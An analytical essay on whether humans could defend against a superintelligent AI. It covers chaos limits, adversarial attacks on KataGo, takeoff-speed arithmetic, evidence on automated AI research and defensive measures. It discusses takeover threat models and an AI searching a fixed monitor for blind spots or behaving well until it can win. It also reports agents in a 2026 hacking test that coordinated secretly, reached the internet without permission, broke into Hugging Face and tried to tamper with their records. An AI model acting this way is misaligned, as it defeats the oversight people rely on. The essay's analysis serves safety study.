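Physics might limit even an AI with unlimited intelligence. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (2023), Jeffrey Heninger and Aysja Johnson argue that some things are impossible for any intelligence to predict. They rely on chaos theory, the study of systems in which small uncertainties grow exponentially. Weather is the standard example. Forecasts for the next few days have steadily improved, but after about ten days the simulations are less accurate than the average weather for that time of year.

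Heninger (2023), in *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball*, works out a case in detail. He imagines a ball bouncing without friction between three round disks, each with a radius R of 2 cm and at least L = 5 cm from the next. Suppose that someone knows the ball's path except for a tiny sideways error. The surface of the disk is curved, so a ball slightly to one side strikes it at a slightly different angle and leaves in a different direction. By the time the ball reaches the next disk, the error has grown by a factor of at least

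2L/R = 10/2 = 5.

After N bounces it has grown by at least 5ᴺ. If the error starts at 10⁻¹⁰ metres, about the width of an atom, then after 12 bounces it is

5¹² × 10⁻¹⁰ m ≈ 2.4 cm,

which is more than the radius of a disk. The predictor no longer knows whether the ball will hit the next disk or miss it. Quantum mechanics rules out fixing the ball's starting position much more precisely than this without making its speed less certain, so no amount of thinking helps. Better instruments help very little even before that limit. Someone who measured a thousand times more accurately would gain only about four more bounces.

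Heninger and Johnson think the same may be true of people. Single neurons and small networks of neurons can behave chaotically, and if this chaos affects what a person does, an AI would find that person harder to manipulate precisely over a long period. They add that nobody yet knows how much chaos there is in the brain as a whole.

The essays drew sharp replies on LessWrong, most of which argued that controlling a system is different from predicting it. Heninger himself notes that professional pinball players repeatedly catch the ball on the flippers and send it up the same safe ramps, which keeps it out of the chaotic part of the table. In the discussion of the pinball essay, one reader quotes the pseudonymous writer Gwern, who claims that professionals can play for days without losing a ball and are limited mostly by fatigue. Another commenter points to experimental fusion reactors, where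 the hot gas is extremely chaotic but fast control systems correct small errors before they can grow. A player could also get a high score by using a magnet or opening the back of the machine.

These replies refute the idea that chaos severely limits what an AI could achieve. A capable agent picks plans that don't depend on things it can't predict, and it only has to beat humans, who face the same chaos with less skill.

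However, the fast control that works in a reactor depends on constant contact. As one commenter on *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* notes, anyone who loses contact with a chaotic system also loses control of it. If an AI had to keep nudging someone to keep them on its side, a few weeks away from screens might undo its influence. The commenter adds that defenders could become hard to predict by basing choices on good random numbers, as in the game of matching pennies. So an AI probably could not start a long, delicate plan and leave it alone. It would have to keep watching and intervening, which gives defenders more chances to notice it or cut it off.

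### A superhuman program with a blind spot

Go is a board game in which two players take turns placing stones and capture each other's groups by surrounding them. MIRI uses it as a leading example of AI surpassing humans. In about a year, programs went from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best. AlphaGo Zero surpassed every human player after three days of playing against itself.

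In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tested whether this kind of superiority makes a program safe from defeat. They targeted KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public, which had learned by playing itself. Its training took as much computation as one high-end graphics chip could perform in 15,000 days. They trained a second program, the adversary, purely to beat KataGo. The adversary played against copies of KataGo that didn't learn from their losses. It could check how KataGo's neural network would respond to any position, but it couldn't read the numbers inside the network. It started against early and weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it improved.

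The first adversary won on a technicality, by tricking KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind under the scoring rules. This worked 99.9 per cent of the time against KataGo playing without looking ahead. After the researchers gave KataGo a rule against premature passing, the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

A second adversary exploits a much deeper weakness. It gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stays above 99 per cent for most of the game, and it often detects the danger only one move before it loses the stones. When KataGo used 4,096 steps of search per move, enough to make it much stronger than the best humans, the adversary won 97 per cent of a thousand games. Even when KataGo used ten million steps, which take more than an hour per move on good home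 hardware, the adversary won 72 per cent of fifty games.

The adversary is bad at Go, and human amateurs beat it easily. Yet it beats KataGo, which beats everyone who plays it in the normal way. The results form a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors, although many people would have expected the stronger Go player to win.

People can use the trick too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, studied the adversary's games and then, without computer help, won more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. The bot had no connection with the team. Other players have since beaten several other leading Go programs in the same way.

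KataGo's developers tried to repair the weakness. From December 2022 they started 0.08 per cent of its training games from positions in which the trap was already under way. This worked against the old adversary, which won none of its fifty games against a KataGo network from May 2023. The researchers then trained the adversary further, and it was soon winning almost half its games by using a slight variation on the ring.

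Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tried harder to build a defence. They tested newer versions of KataGo that had trained on more of these positions. They trained another version over nine rounds, in each of which an attacker looked for a new trick and KataGo learned to stop it. They also built a Go program on a different kind of neural network, a vision transformer, in case the weakness came from the old kind. Newly trained attackers beat all three defences, nearly always by using a ring.

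| Program under attack | Search steps per move | Games the attacker won | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo in 2022, no repair | 4,096 | 97% | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo in May 2023, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | 47% | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo in December 2023, with more such training | 4,096 | 65% | Tseng and colleagues |
| KataGo in May 2024, with more again | 65,536 | 56% | Tseng and colleagues |
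| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% | Tseng and colleagues |
| New program with a vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% | Tseng and colleagues |

The repairs did make KataGo harder to beat. One new attacker won 81 per cent of games against the nine-round version when it used 512 search steps, but only 4 per cent when it used 4,096. But an attacker designed to explore found a trick that needs no ring, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, and won 91 per cent of games with it against the December 2023 network at 512 steps. Tseng and colleagues found that any one known attack is easy to stop. However, stopping it doesn't help the program stop the next one, even when a human would see the two as nearly the same.

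### Which side is KataGo?

Superhuman skill alone does not show that an AI is unbeatable. KataGo plays Go far better than any person, but it still falls into a trap that novices can easily learn to avoid. A superintelligence might also have blind spots. However, by Bostrom's definition it would be far more general than a Go program, and it might notice that it kept losing in the same way.

The blind spot was hard to find. People had used KataGo since 2019, including many professionals who studied its moves closely, and apparently none of them had exploited the flaw. Finding the ring attack took the equivalent of more than 2,200 days on one graphics chip, about 14 per cent of the computing used to train KataGo. The adversary could lose any number of games while it learned, against an opponent that never changed. Humans at war with a hostile AI would have no unchanging copy of it to practise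 on, and they might not survive their first defeat.

However, humans could search for weaknesses beforehand. A company that trains an AI can keep copies of it and run attacks against one for months before connecting the system to anything important. The Go researchers were in a similar position. The results would be less reliable if the AI kept learning after its release or could tell that it was being tested.

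The same experiments look worse for humans if the roles are reversed. If people guard an AI with a monitoring program that never changes, and the AI obtains a copy, it can search for the monitor's blind spot. It may have a great deal of patience and computing power for the search. Tseng and colleagues interpret their results as a sign that attackers have the advantage over defenders. They suggest defences that keep updating while an attacker is still looking for a way in. In a conflict with AI, this would mean keeping the details of a monitor secret and changing it often. These measures would delay the AI, but they wouldn't make the monitor perfect.

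### How big a head start can skill overcome?

Go players of unequal strength can make a game fairer by giving the weaker player extra stones at the start. Pelrine used the ring trick to beat the KataGo bot even after giving it nine extra stones. Wang and colleagues mention this to show how strong the trick is, since a human professional with nine extra stones would beat any opponent, human or AI, virtually every time. So in ordinary play, superhuman skill can't overcome a large enough head start, and in Go nine stones is enough.

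Chess has a similar custom in which the stronger player starts without one of their pieces. Modern engines can start without a knight and still beat grandmasters in fast games, but winning is harder when the humans have longer to think. Skill can therefore overcome some serious disadvantages, especially against an opponent in a hurry, but not all of them.

One commenter under the pinball essay argues from the Go handicap that even an infinite intelligence, limited to legal Go moves, would lose to an average player with enough extra stones. He thinks most stories of AI catastrophe fail for this reason, because an AI would lack the information and machinery to carry them out. Another commenter accepts the point about stones but doubts that humans will keep theirs, since people who aren't worried are "actively trying to give the AIs as many stones as they can".

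The second commenter has found the main weakness in the comparison. Humans begin with nearly all the resources, including the factories, power stations and armies, while an AI begins with whatever its developers connect it to. But unlike a handicap in Go, which is fixed before the first move, this advantage shrinks if the AI earns money, wins allies or runs more of the economy. Nobody has measured how much money or territory a given lead in intelligence is worth outside a game. Some defences would probably stop a superintelligence on a locked server but be useless against the same system after it had spent ten years managing the world's supply chains.

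## How does the speed of takeoff change the answer?

The Zeus Paradox applies only once an AI is unbeatable. Until then a plan can work, even by Lopez's reasoning, so the value of planning depends on how long AI systems stay dangerous but beatable. Over twenty years, people can watch AIs misbehave, repair their defences and try again. If the period lasts only a weekend, Lopez is right in practice, even though the argument from N+1 doesn't establish it.

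The window is the period that starts when some AI could cause a catastrophe if nobody stopped it and ends when nobody could stop it. Both points depend on the AI's abilities and on how much people have handed over to it.

### One project or the whole economy

The mathematician I.J. Good wrote in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, credit Yudkowsky with extending Good's argument and popularising the term "recursive self-improvement".

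In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky argued that takeoff would be fast and local. In his scenario, one project works out how to build an AI that can improve itself, and within weeks or even hours that AI is far ahead of everyone else's. If he is right, nearly all useful preparation has to happen before takeoff. Most of it also falls to the people building that one AI, because nobody else may know that takeoff has started.

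Hanson thought that progress in AI would resemble progress elsewhere in the economy, where most innovations are small and come from many places. A firm that got ahead would still depend on its suppliers, and its rivals would copy it. Growth might become very fast, but it would be spread across the whole economy, and no single AI would gain a decisive strategic advantage. People could adapt laws and institutions as they went along. Humans could still lose control to a whole economy of AIs, but they would have more time and more possible allies.

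Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, set out a third view in 2018. He defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. He argued that before anyone builds an AI that is extraordinarily good at research, someone will have built one that is merely very good, and companies will already be using it. On this view, people can study misaligned AIs that are too weak to win, and can use AI tools to help solve the problem of misalignment. Even a four-year doubling would be much faster than recent growth, since world output has recently taken about two decades to double.

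Someone can believe in a gradual takeoff and still expect it to be short or to come soon. Christiano is now among the most alarmed people in the field. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) reports that in September he saw a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that by November he thought there was a reasonable chance of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people, or of a government being overthrown. The magazine calls this an outlier even among people who worry about AI takeover. His alarm is compatible with his belief in a gradual takeoff, because "gradual" means only that each AI is somewhat better than the one before, however few steps are left and however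 soon the next one comes.

Participants in the old debate also treated "local" and "distributed" as opposites. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that recursive improvement doesn't require one AI to rewrite itself. The loop can run through many AI agents, human researchers, automated tests and data centres, so long as the improvements from one cycle help to produce those of the next. AI companies already work roughly like this. The process inside each company is as distributed as Hanson expected, but there are only a few such companies, and one of them might still get far ahead of the rest.

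If one did, Palladium doubts that the result would be a single stable power. It argues that any large mind or state needs specialised parts, which develop interests of their own and come into conflict when there is no outside enemy to unite them. This would be little help to human defenders. By the magazine's account, minds and states are most united while they pursue narrow aims against outside resistance, so an AI would be most united while it was fighting humans and would break up after it had won.

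### Bostrom's formula

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* offers a way to state the disagreement about speed. The rate at which an AI improves equals optimisation power divided by recalcitrance:

rate of improvement = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance.

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort going into improving the system, whether it comes from people or from the AI. Recalcitrance is how much of that effort each further unit of improvement takes. The formula is close to being a definition, so it can't show that takeoff will be fast, but it does show that people would have to estimate these two quantities to predict the speed.

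Suppose the AI does most of the work on its successors, so that optimisation power grows in proportion to the AI's capability, I. If recalcitrance stays the same, the rate of improvement is proportional to I, so growth is exponential and every doubling takes the same time. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to I, the rate of improvement is constant, and each doubling takes twice as long as the one before. If recalcitrance falls as 1/I, the rate of improvement is proportional to I², and each doubling takes half as long as the one before.

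Yudkowsky's account requires recalcitrance, the difficulty of making an AI more intelligent, to fall or at least stay low while the AI's contribution to its own improvement grows very large. Hanson is sceptical about single breakthroughs, which amounts to expecting that recalcitrance won't fall much for any one project. Bostrom thought a fast takeoff was more likely than a slow one, partly because an AI might cross the range of human ability quickly even if people had taken decades to build one that reached the bottom of that range.

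### How long would six doublings take?

Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose that six doublings of capability, a factor of 64, separate an AI that is dangerous from one that is unbeatable, and that the first doubling takes four months. If the others take four months each as well, the window lasts

4 × 6 = 24 months.

If each doubling takes 70 per cent as long as the one before, it lasts

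4 × (1 + 0.7 + 0.7² + 0.7³ + 0.7⁴ + 0.7⁵) ≈ 11.8 months,

and at 50 per cent the same sum comes to about 7.9 months. Acceleration therefore cuts the window by half or by two thirds, which is serious but still leaves most of a year. The bigger change is in how the time is distributed.

| Length of each doubling | Whole window | Time left after three doublings | Time gained if "unbeatable" is one doubling further away |
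|---|---|---|---|
| 30% longer than the last | 51 months | 35 months | 19 months |
| Always four months | 24 months | 12 months | 4 months |
| 70% of the last | 11.8 months | 3 months | 14 days |
| 50% of the last | 7.9 months | 27 days | 2 days |

In the 50 per cent case, where each doubling takes half as long as the one before, the first three doublings take seven months and the last three take less than one. A government that waited until three of the six doublings were over would have 27 days left. Defences also gain less time in a faster takeoff. If better security meant that an AI had to be twice as capable before it became unbeatable, defenders would gain four months in a steady takeoff but only two days in the fastest one.

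Real research may not be able to speed up like this for long. If the 50 per cent series continued for ever, it would fit infinitely many doublings into eight months. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) shows that growth can't head towards infinity at a fixed date like this unless the generation time, the time it takes to go once around the feedback loop, rapidly approaches zero. He also describes a neglected class of growth that is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite in a finite time.

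The sixth doubling in the 50 per cent case would take about four days, whereas training a leading model can now take three months or more. To sustain that pace, developers would need to improve a model repeatedly without retraining it from scratch. If no doubling could take less than a month, the window would be ten months instead of 7.9, and the extra time would come at the end, when defenders would need it most.

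All of these figures need a unit of AI capability that tracks the power to win a conflict, and nobody has shown that any measured index does. Two common measures are the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests, and the time horizon published by METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems. The time horizon is the length of task an AI can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. An AI that could do tasks twice as long might be slightly harder to defeat, or it might have gained the one skill that makes defeating it impossible, so the six doublings could be two or twenty.

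### Is AI research speeding itself up?

Arguments about feedback loops can now draw on some evidence, because AI systems do much of the work inside the companies that build them. The most prominent review of this evidence is *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. It cites Anthropic's own report that AI systems completed 26 per cent of the company's research and development in August 2026 with only high-level human supervision, up from 1 per cent in March.

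One analysis concentrates on software improvements, because a company can put a better AI to work on research almost at once, whereas new chips take years to design and manufacture. It estimates that once AIs match expert researchers at about today's running costs, a single company's computers could support the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. The leading companies now employ thousands.

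Whether this workforce keeps speeding up depends on how quickly ideas become harder to find. Economists capture this with r, the returns to research effort. If r is below 1, diminishing returns outweigh the growth of the AI workforce and progress slows. Progress stays at the same pace if r is exactly 1 and accelerates if r is above 1. From historical data on three areas of AI research, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill obtained central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9. Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, AI progress would be ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation. A year's progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks, and a four-month doubling would take twelve days.

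Several things could prevent a fast takeoff. If the experiments researchers use to test ideas need more computing power in proportion to the size of the largest models, the limited data suggest that software alone can't produce an intelligence explosion. Nobody outside the AI companies knows whether they do. Some tasks may be hard to automate, and the supply of text from the internet will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. AIs can partly replace that text by practising on problems where a computer can check the answer. This works much better for mathematics and programming than for biology, where checking an answer may require a slow experiment.

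Cunningham and colleagues have tried to measure whether the loop is already strong enough to sustain itself. They track algorithmic efficiency, which goes up when developers need less computing power to train a model to a given level. A gain in efficiency affects later gains in two ways. It changes how hard the next improvement is to find, and it produces a better AI that can help to look for it. Suppose that a 1 per cent gain in efficiency raises the rate of new improvements by *a* per cent through the first route and by *b* per cent through the second. If the company adds no staff or computers, progress accelerates only when

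a + b > 1.

So Good's "unquestionably" was too strong, because AIs could do all the research and the sum could still be below 1.

In their rough calibration, the loop could sustain an acceleration by itself only if each one-point rise on the Epoch index made AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. They estimate that the gain has been about 9 per cent since coding agents appeared, so the loop is too weak, though they find ample evidence that it has been getting stronger. They rely on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, which is weak evidence, and they describe the uncertainty as vast.

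They also expect AI to help with some parts of the work more than others, which could produce a growth spurt that then stops. Suppose training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of compute, and AI learns to reduce the compute needed for only one of them. Even if that process came to need no compute at all, the total would only halve. A spurt like this could use up part of the window and then give people more time, but at the time they would have trouble telling it from the start of an explosion.

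Newer evidence points to a faster pace. In November 2026 METR published the results of an 11-week investigation at Anthropic by four of its researchers. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not have surprised it. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. But outsiders can't check the estimate, because Anthropic redacted the most important data, saying that competitors could use it. Mother Jones quotes a sceptic who thinks the report "is missing too much", and adds that METR can't do this kind of work without Anthropic's cooperation.

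AI could double the pace of research without making it faster still next year, so the pace could double even if the feedback loop is too weak to sustain itself. Defenders could therefore lose half their time without any explosion. If each of the six doublings took two months instead of four, the window would last 12 months instead of 24, about the same as in the 70 per cent case.

Lifland and colleagues, who forecast AI progress at the AI Futures Project, responded by bringing their predictions forward. All of them now think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They roughly mean an AI that a company would rather rely on alone than have the best human researchers working without AI. They published in a hurry and warn that their modelling may contain errors. The doublings might get much shorter once such an AI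 exists, though it would not necessarily be unbeatable.

The best evidence on the other side comes from ordinary work. Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong, and that real research is much messier. Using OpenAI and Google data on their internal use of AI, he finds that the tasks AI can handle are far shorter than the forecasts imply. At OpenAI, the length of real tasks that AI completes 80 per cent of the time grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than an extrapolation of METR's chart or the AI Futures Project's original scenario predicted. He uses little or no data from Anthropic, because it has not published comparable figures, so his findings don't directly contradict METR's.

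Naam's point applies to war and takeover as well as research, since they are messy too. But some dangerous skills are easy to practise because the result is clear. An attempt to break into a computer system, for example, either works or fails. Cunningham and colleagues allow for the possibility that AI improves much faster at optimising algorithms while its broader usefulness grows at the old rate, and Chan and colleagues think AI could become superhuman at hacking long before it is superhuman in general. The world may therefore face different dangers at different times. For instance, an AI might be able to break into any computer network but still be unable to run a factory.

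### What can wait for later AI?

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue against an all-or-nothing view similar to Lopez's. On this view, alignment is the only job worth doing now, because if people fail at it, humanity loses power permanently, and if they succeed, the aligned AI solves every other problem. Lopez also arrives at a single job, though his is to prevent a hostile superintelligence.

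MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that an intelligence explosion would bring a series of dangers, and that alignment removes only some of them. They estimate that the research effort available from AI is growing about 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows by about 4 per cent. If these trends continue after AI's effort matches that of humans, they expect a century of technological progress in less than a decade. In that time, new weapons could arrive, and a small group could gain the means to take over a country using AI that obeys it perfectly.

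"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" illustrates the pace with a version of the past century in which events happen ten times faster. The United States drops the first atomic bomb three months after starting the Manhattan Project, and the Cuban missile crisis is over in 31 hours. Decisions would get worse because people and their institutions would be no quicker than before, as if everyone had lived through the century awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

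A later, more capable AI could help with many of these problems, so it makes sense to leave some of the work to it. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that waiting fails for dangers that will arrive before there is an aligned superintelligence to help with them, and for problems whose solutions are only available beforehand. For example, rival powers may agree to share the benefits of AGI while none of them knows who will build it first, but the winner has much less reason to agree afterwards. Slow institutions also have to start changing early if they are to act faster when it matters.

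Most of the preparations MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend starting now are of this second kind. Governments could make sure that data centres and the chip supply chain are spread across several democracies and many parties keep access to the best AI. They could remove rules that needlessly stop officials from using advanced AI, and begin designing institutions for questions such as the rights of digital beings or claims to resources in space. Developers could build AI tools for negotiation and decision-making early enough for people to get used to them. MacAskill and Moorhouse also want the politicians and executives with the most power over AI to be competent and accountable, and more people to understand what may be coming.

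By the same reasoning, a problem can wait if it will arise only after trustworthy AI is available and its solution needs nothing in place beforehand. Much technical design work probably meets this condition. Chan and colleagues note, for example, that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to one person after another. Vaccine design can therefore wait for better AI, but the factories have to be built in advance. In computer security, where attack and defence both happen in software, AI defenders may be able to keep pace.

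Leaving work to later AI assumes that the later AI will be aligned. If it is secretly misaligned, people who ask it to plan their defences are asking the adversary. Measures for catching an untrustworthy AI are therefore the last ones people should leave to it.

This is a stronger reply to the all-or-nothing view than to Lopez. MacAskill and Moorhouse show that work other than alignment can be useful, mainly in futures where no AI takes over. They don't claim that negotiation tools or well-placed data centres would defeat a hostile superintelligence, and an early catastrophe would make most of the work they list irrelevant. But that work is still quite valuable unless such a catastrophe is nearly certain, and the Zeus Paradox gives no reason to think it is.

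### Would anyone get a usable warning?

Those who expect a sudden end can accept that there will be a window and still argue that it won't help, because people won't know they are in it or won't learn anything from it that applies later. MIRI, as described above, expects a superintelligence to seem harmless until it can win. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky adds that safety methods that work on weak systems may all fail together when capability rises quickly. If an AI behaves well because it would lose a fight, even years of watching it give no evidence about how it will behave once it would win.

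Secrecy makes this worse. Companies use their most capable systems internally first, and Chan and colleagues warn that companies could automate a large share of research without anyone outside noticing. In the fastest case in the table, the decisive changes happen in under a month, so a regulator who receives monthly reports could see worrying signs in one and be too late to act by the next.

One version of this reply is already wrong, because there has been a warning. In July 2026 OpenAI gave about 1,200 AI agents a set of hacking tests to complete in isolation from each other. Chan and colleagues report that the agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission, broke into the AI company Hugging Face to get private information, and tried to tamper with the records of what they had done. Outside researchers were able to investigate afterwards,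 which they could not have done with an opponent that foresees everything. The agents were beatable and, on a modest definition, dangerous, so the period when AI is both has already begun.

It is less clear that people can use such warnings. The incident helped to alarm researchers, but nobody could work out from it how many doublings remain. Chan and colleagues conclude that legal, institutional and physical safeguards, which can take years to build, must be ready in advance so that people can activate them as evidence comes in. This seems the right response to the doubters as well. The lack of a usable warning would count heavily against any plan to wait and see, but it would be a reason to build defences earlier, provided they would still work when needed.

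It is also unsafe to plan for a single date. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below a half, and says he has seen no plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if someone builds it that year. He thinks a plan is bad if it can't work by 2027, or if it depends entirely on that date and has no fallback for a longer wait.

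## Is defensive work wasted, useful or harmful?

The Zeus Paradox implies that building defences early is useless, because a superintelligence would get past all of them. Some people think defences could still save civilisation, partly because most attackers are far weaker than a superintelligence. Another argument is that safety measures do harm by letting people build more powerful AI before anything goes wrong.

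Tamlyn Hunt, a scholar at the University of California, Santa Barbara, comes close to Lopez's verdict in a Scientific American opinion piece, *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence*. He argues that every method of controlling AI works only with some probability and that a superintelligence will exploit any hole, however small, though he doesn't define it as unbeatable. He asked Jan Leike, then OpenAI's head of AI safety, whether safety methods therefore had to be perfect. Leike answered that nothing in the real world is perfect, and that a method is either good enough or not. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, whose work Hunt relies on, told him that research might raise the chance of a controllable AI from 1 per cent to maybe 2. Hunt thought it more likely that research would raise it from one in a trillion to two in a trillion.

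The gap between these guesses matters. If eight billion lives are at stake, raising the chance of survival by one percentage point saves 80 million lives on average, while raising it by one in a trillion saves less than a hundredth of a life. Hunt and Yampolskiy were discussing control of AI, but the same calculation applies to defence. The claim that defensive work is wasted depends on a number closer to Hunt's, and his only evidence for that number is his claim about tiny holes.

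### Limiting the damage instead of the attacker

Sotos, a physician and retired US Air Force colonel, argues against this kind of despair in *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence*, under the heading "Mistaken Hopelessness". He distinguishes a mind, which he calls the central system, from the peripheral systems it acts through. The mind could be a person, a program or the two together, and the peripheral systems include nuclear weapons, laboratories, power grids and even speech. A mind can't hurt anyone without peripheral systems, while an asteroid can destroy a civilisation with no mind involved. Stalin had an ordinary human brain, but the Soviet security apparatus let him kill a million people in two years of peace, which he couldn't have done in Switzerland. Sotos therefore recommends assuming the worst about the mind and limiting the harm anyone could do with the peripheral systems.

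His most obvious reason for doing defensive work is that a superintelligence may never appear, whereas malicious people with powerful software already exist. He adds that software with superhuman skill in biotechnology must come before superintelligence, because a superintelligence has to excel in virtually every domain. This doesn't quite follow, since one general system might surpass humans in biology and everything else at about the same time. But whichever comes first, laboratories and water supplies already need protection from people.

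Sotos also thinks defences might work against a superintelligence itself. Suppose a machine becomes superintelligent in minutes and immediately devises a plan that no human could stop once it was complete. If the plan requires seven billion doses of vaccine-resistant smallpox, or a radio transmitter every thousand feet across the world, the machine will have to wait for them. Sotos calls this delay a "vulnerability window", during which people who have prepared could still stop the plan. The window opens after the machine has become superintelligent, so even a takeoff lasting a weekend wouldn't remove it.

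The weakness of this argument is that the machine chooses the plan. It could pick one that needs few physical goods, or behave well until it had collected everything it needed. Sotos's example of seven billion doses favours the argument, because an infectious disease spreads by itself and wouldn't need a dose for each person. So defenders would gain most by removing the quick options first, until every remaining plan required something slow or conspicuous.

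(Sotos also observes that snakes, with their tiny brains, bite five million people a year and kill a hundred thousand. This does show that intellect isn't everything, but snakes have never threatened to take over from humans, and a few human successes against a superintelligence wouldn't decide a war.)

### One more person who could end the world

Sotos tries to measure how much danger a superintelligence would add to a world that is already dangerous. Suppose that N people act independently and each has a probability P of ending civilisation in any given year. The median lifetime of civilisation, T, is the number of years after which it has a 50 per cent chance of still existing:

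T = ln 0.5 ÷ (N × ln(1 − P)).

Sotos imagines 3,000 molecular biologists who know how to end civilisation, each with a one-in-a-million chance of doing so in a year. This gives

T ≈ 0.693 ÷ 0.003 ≈ 231 years.

He then adds a superintelligence with the same one-in-a-million chance, which raises N to 3,001 and lowers the median by only 28 days. With 30,000 biologists, the median is 23 years, and adding one more entity shortens it by less than seven hours. The reduction is roughly proportional to 1/N², so Sotos concludes that the first superintelligence might matter no more than the arrival of one more biologist.

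The 28 days come straight from the assumption that a superintelligence is no more dangerous than a biologist. Sotos realises that many people will reject this, and tries larger numbers. He says that a superintelligence a hundred times as dangerous would be "hardly a newsworthy event", although by his formula it costs about seven years. He then turns to a 2008 survey in which specialists put the chance of a superintelligent machine killing a billion people before 2100 at 5 per cent. To be generous, he uses 5 per cent a year instead. Small risks simply add up, so this machine is equivalent to 50,000 more people with a one-in-a-million chance each, and the median becomes

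T ≈ 0.693 ÷ (0.003 + 0.05) ≈ 13 years.

| Yearly risk from the superintelligence | Median lifetime of civilisation | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| No superintelligence | 231 years | – |
| One in a million | 231 years | 28 days |
| One in ten thousand | 224 years | 7 years |
| 5 per cent spread over 92 years | 195 years | 36 years |
| 5 per cent every year | 13 years | 218 years |

Sotos replies that 50,000 people with the power to end civilisation are a more immediate and more probable danger than a murderous machine. Even if he is right, the machine still matters, because adding it to those 50,000 people cuts civilisation's median survival time from about 14 years to seven.

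He may also have overestimated how many such people there are. As a rough measure of who might have the knowledge, he counts about 180,000 people who published five or more papers on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015. This makes the median only 3.8 years. If all of them had been that dangerous since 2015, civilisation would have had about a one-in-seven chance of lasting until late 2026. We may have been lucky, but it is more likely that far fewer people have the ability, or that they are much less inclined to use it. (Sotos grants that an attack might also take a great deal of money, which would reduce the number to a few thousand.)

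So the arithmetic doesn't show that superintelligence is unimportant. The value of a defence depends on whether it also works against the machine. In the 13-year case, a measure that halved the risk from both people and the machine would double the median to 26 years. If it halved only the risk from people, it would add less than five months. Lopez would expect the second result, since he assumes that nothing reduces the risk from the machine. His conclusion also depends almost entirely on that assumption.

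### Filters, better code and loyal assistants

Sotos is pessimistic about defence in biology, partly because a medicine has to be safe and a weapon doesn't. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, is more hopeful. He set out his general view in a 2023 essay, "My techno-optimism", a response to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (Fortune, 2023). Andreessen wanted all technology to advance faster, whereas Buterin wants people to speed up the technologies that protect them, an approach he calls defensive acceleration.

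Buterin (2025) applied this to AI takeover in *My response to AI 2027*. *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others, is a scenario in which humanity's fate depends on superhuman AI built by 2027. In its bad ending, an AI that already runs much of the world spreads a dozen silent diseases in 2030 and kills almost everyone within hours. Buterin objects that the leading AI gains godlike powers while everyone else's defences stay about where they are now. Yet in the scenario, medicine has cured cancer and ageing by 2029. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover the prairies with factories, the second-strongest can install lamps and air filters.

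Buterin estimates that better air could cut the spread of airborne disease by a factor of four, immediate warnings to infected people by three, and a modest boost to the immune system by one and a half. Together these give

4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18,

and he puts the overall reduction at perhaps 10 to 20 times. He says this would stop every existing airborne disease, including measles. That is true only near the top of his range, since a person with measles infects roughly 12 to 18 others where nobody is immune. The three factors are also guesses, and they multiply like this only if the measures don't overlap. Still, equipment of this kind works without anyone knowing who made the disease or why, so it doesn't require people to predict a superintelligence's moves.

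Buterin is just as optimistic about computer security. If only an attacker has a superintelligent bug-finder, the attacker will find many bugs, but if developers have one too, they can find the bugs before they release the software. Buterin concedes that most security experts are less hopeful than he is. He replies that if a hundred million superintelligent copies can't write secure code for the systems that keep people alive, then superintelligence is much less powerful than *AI 2027* assumes. Against manipulation, he wants everyone to have an AI on their own device that is loyal to them and checks what they are told. At first, it might be enough to equip the politicians, officials and programmers who make the crucial decisions.

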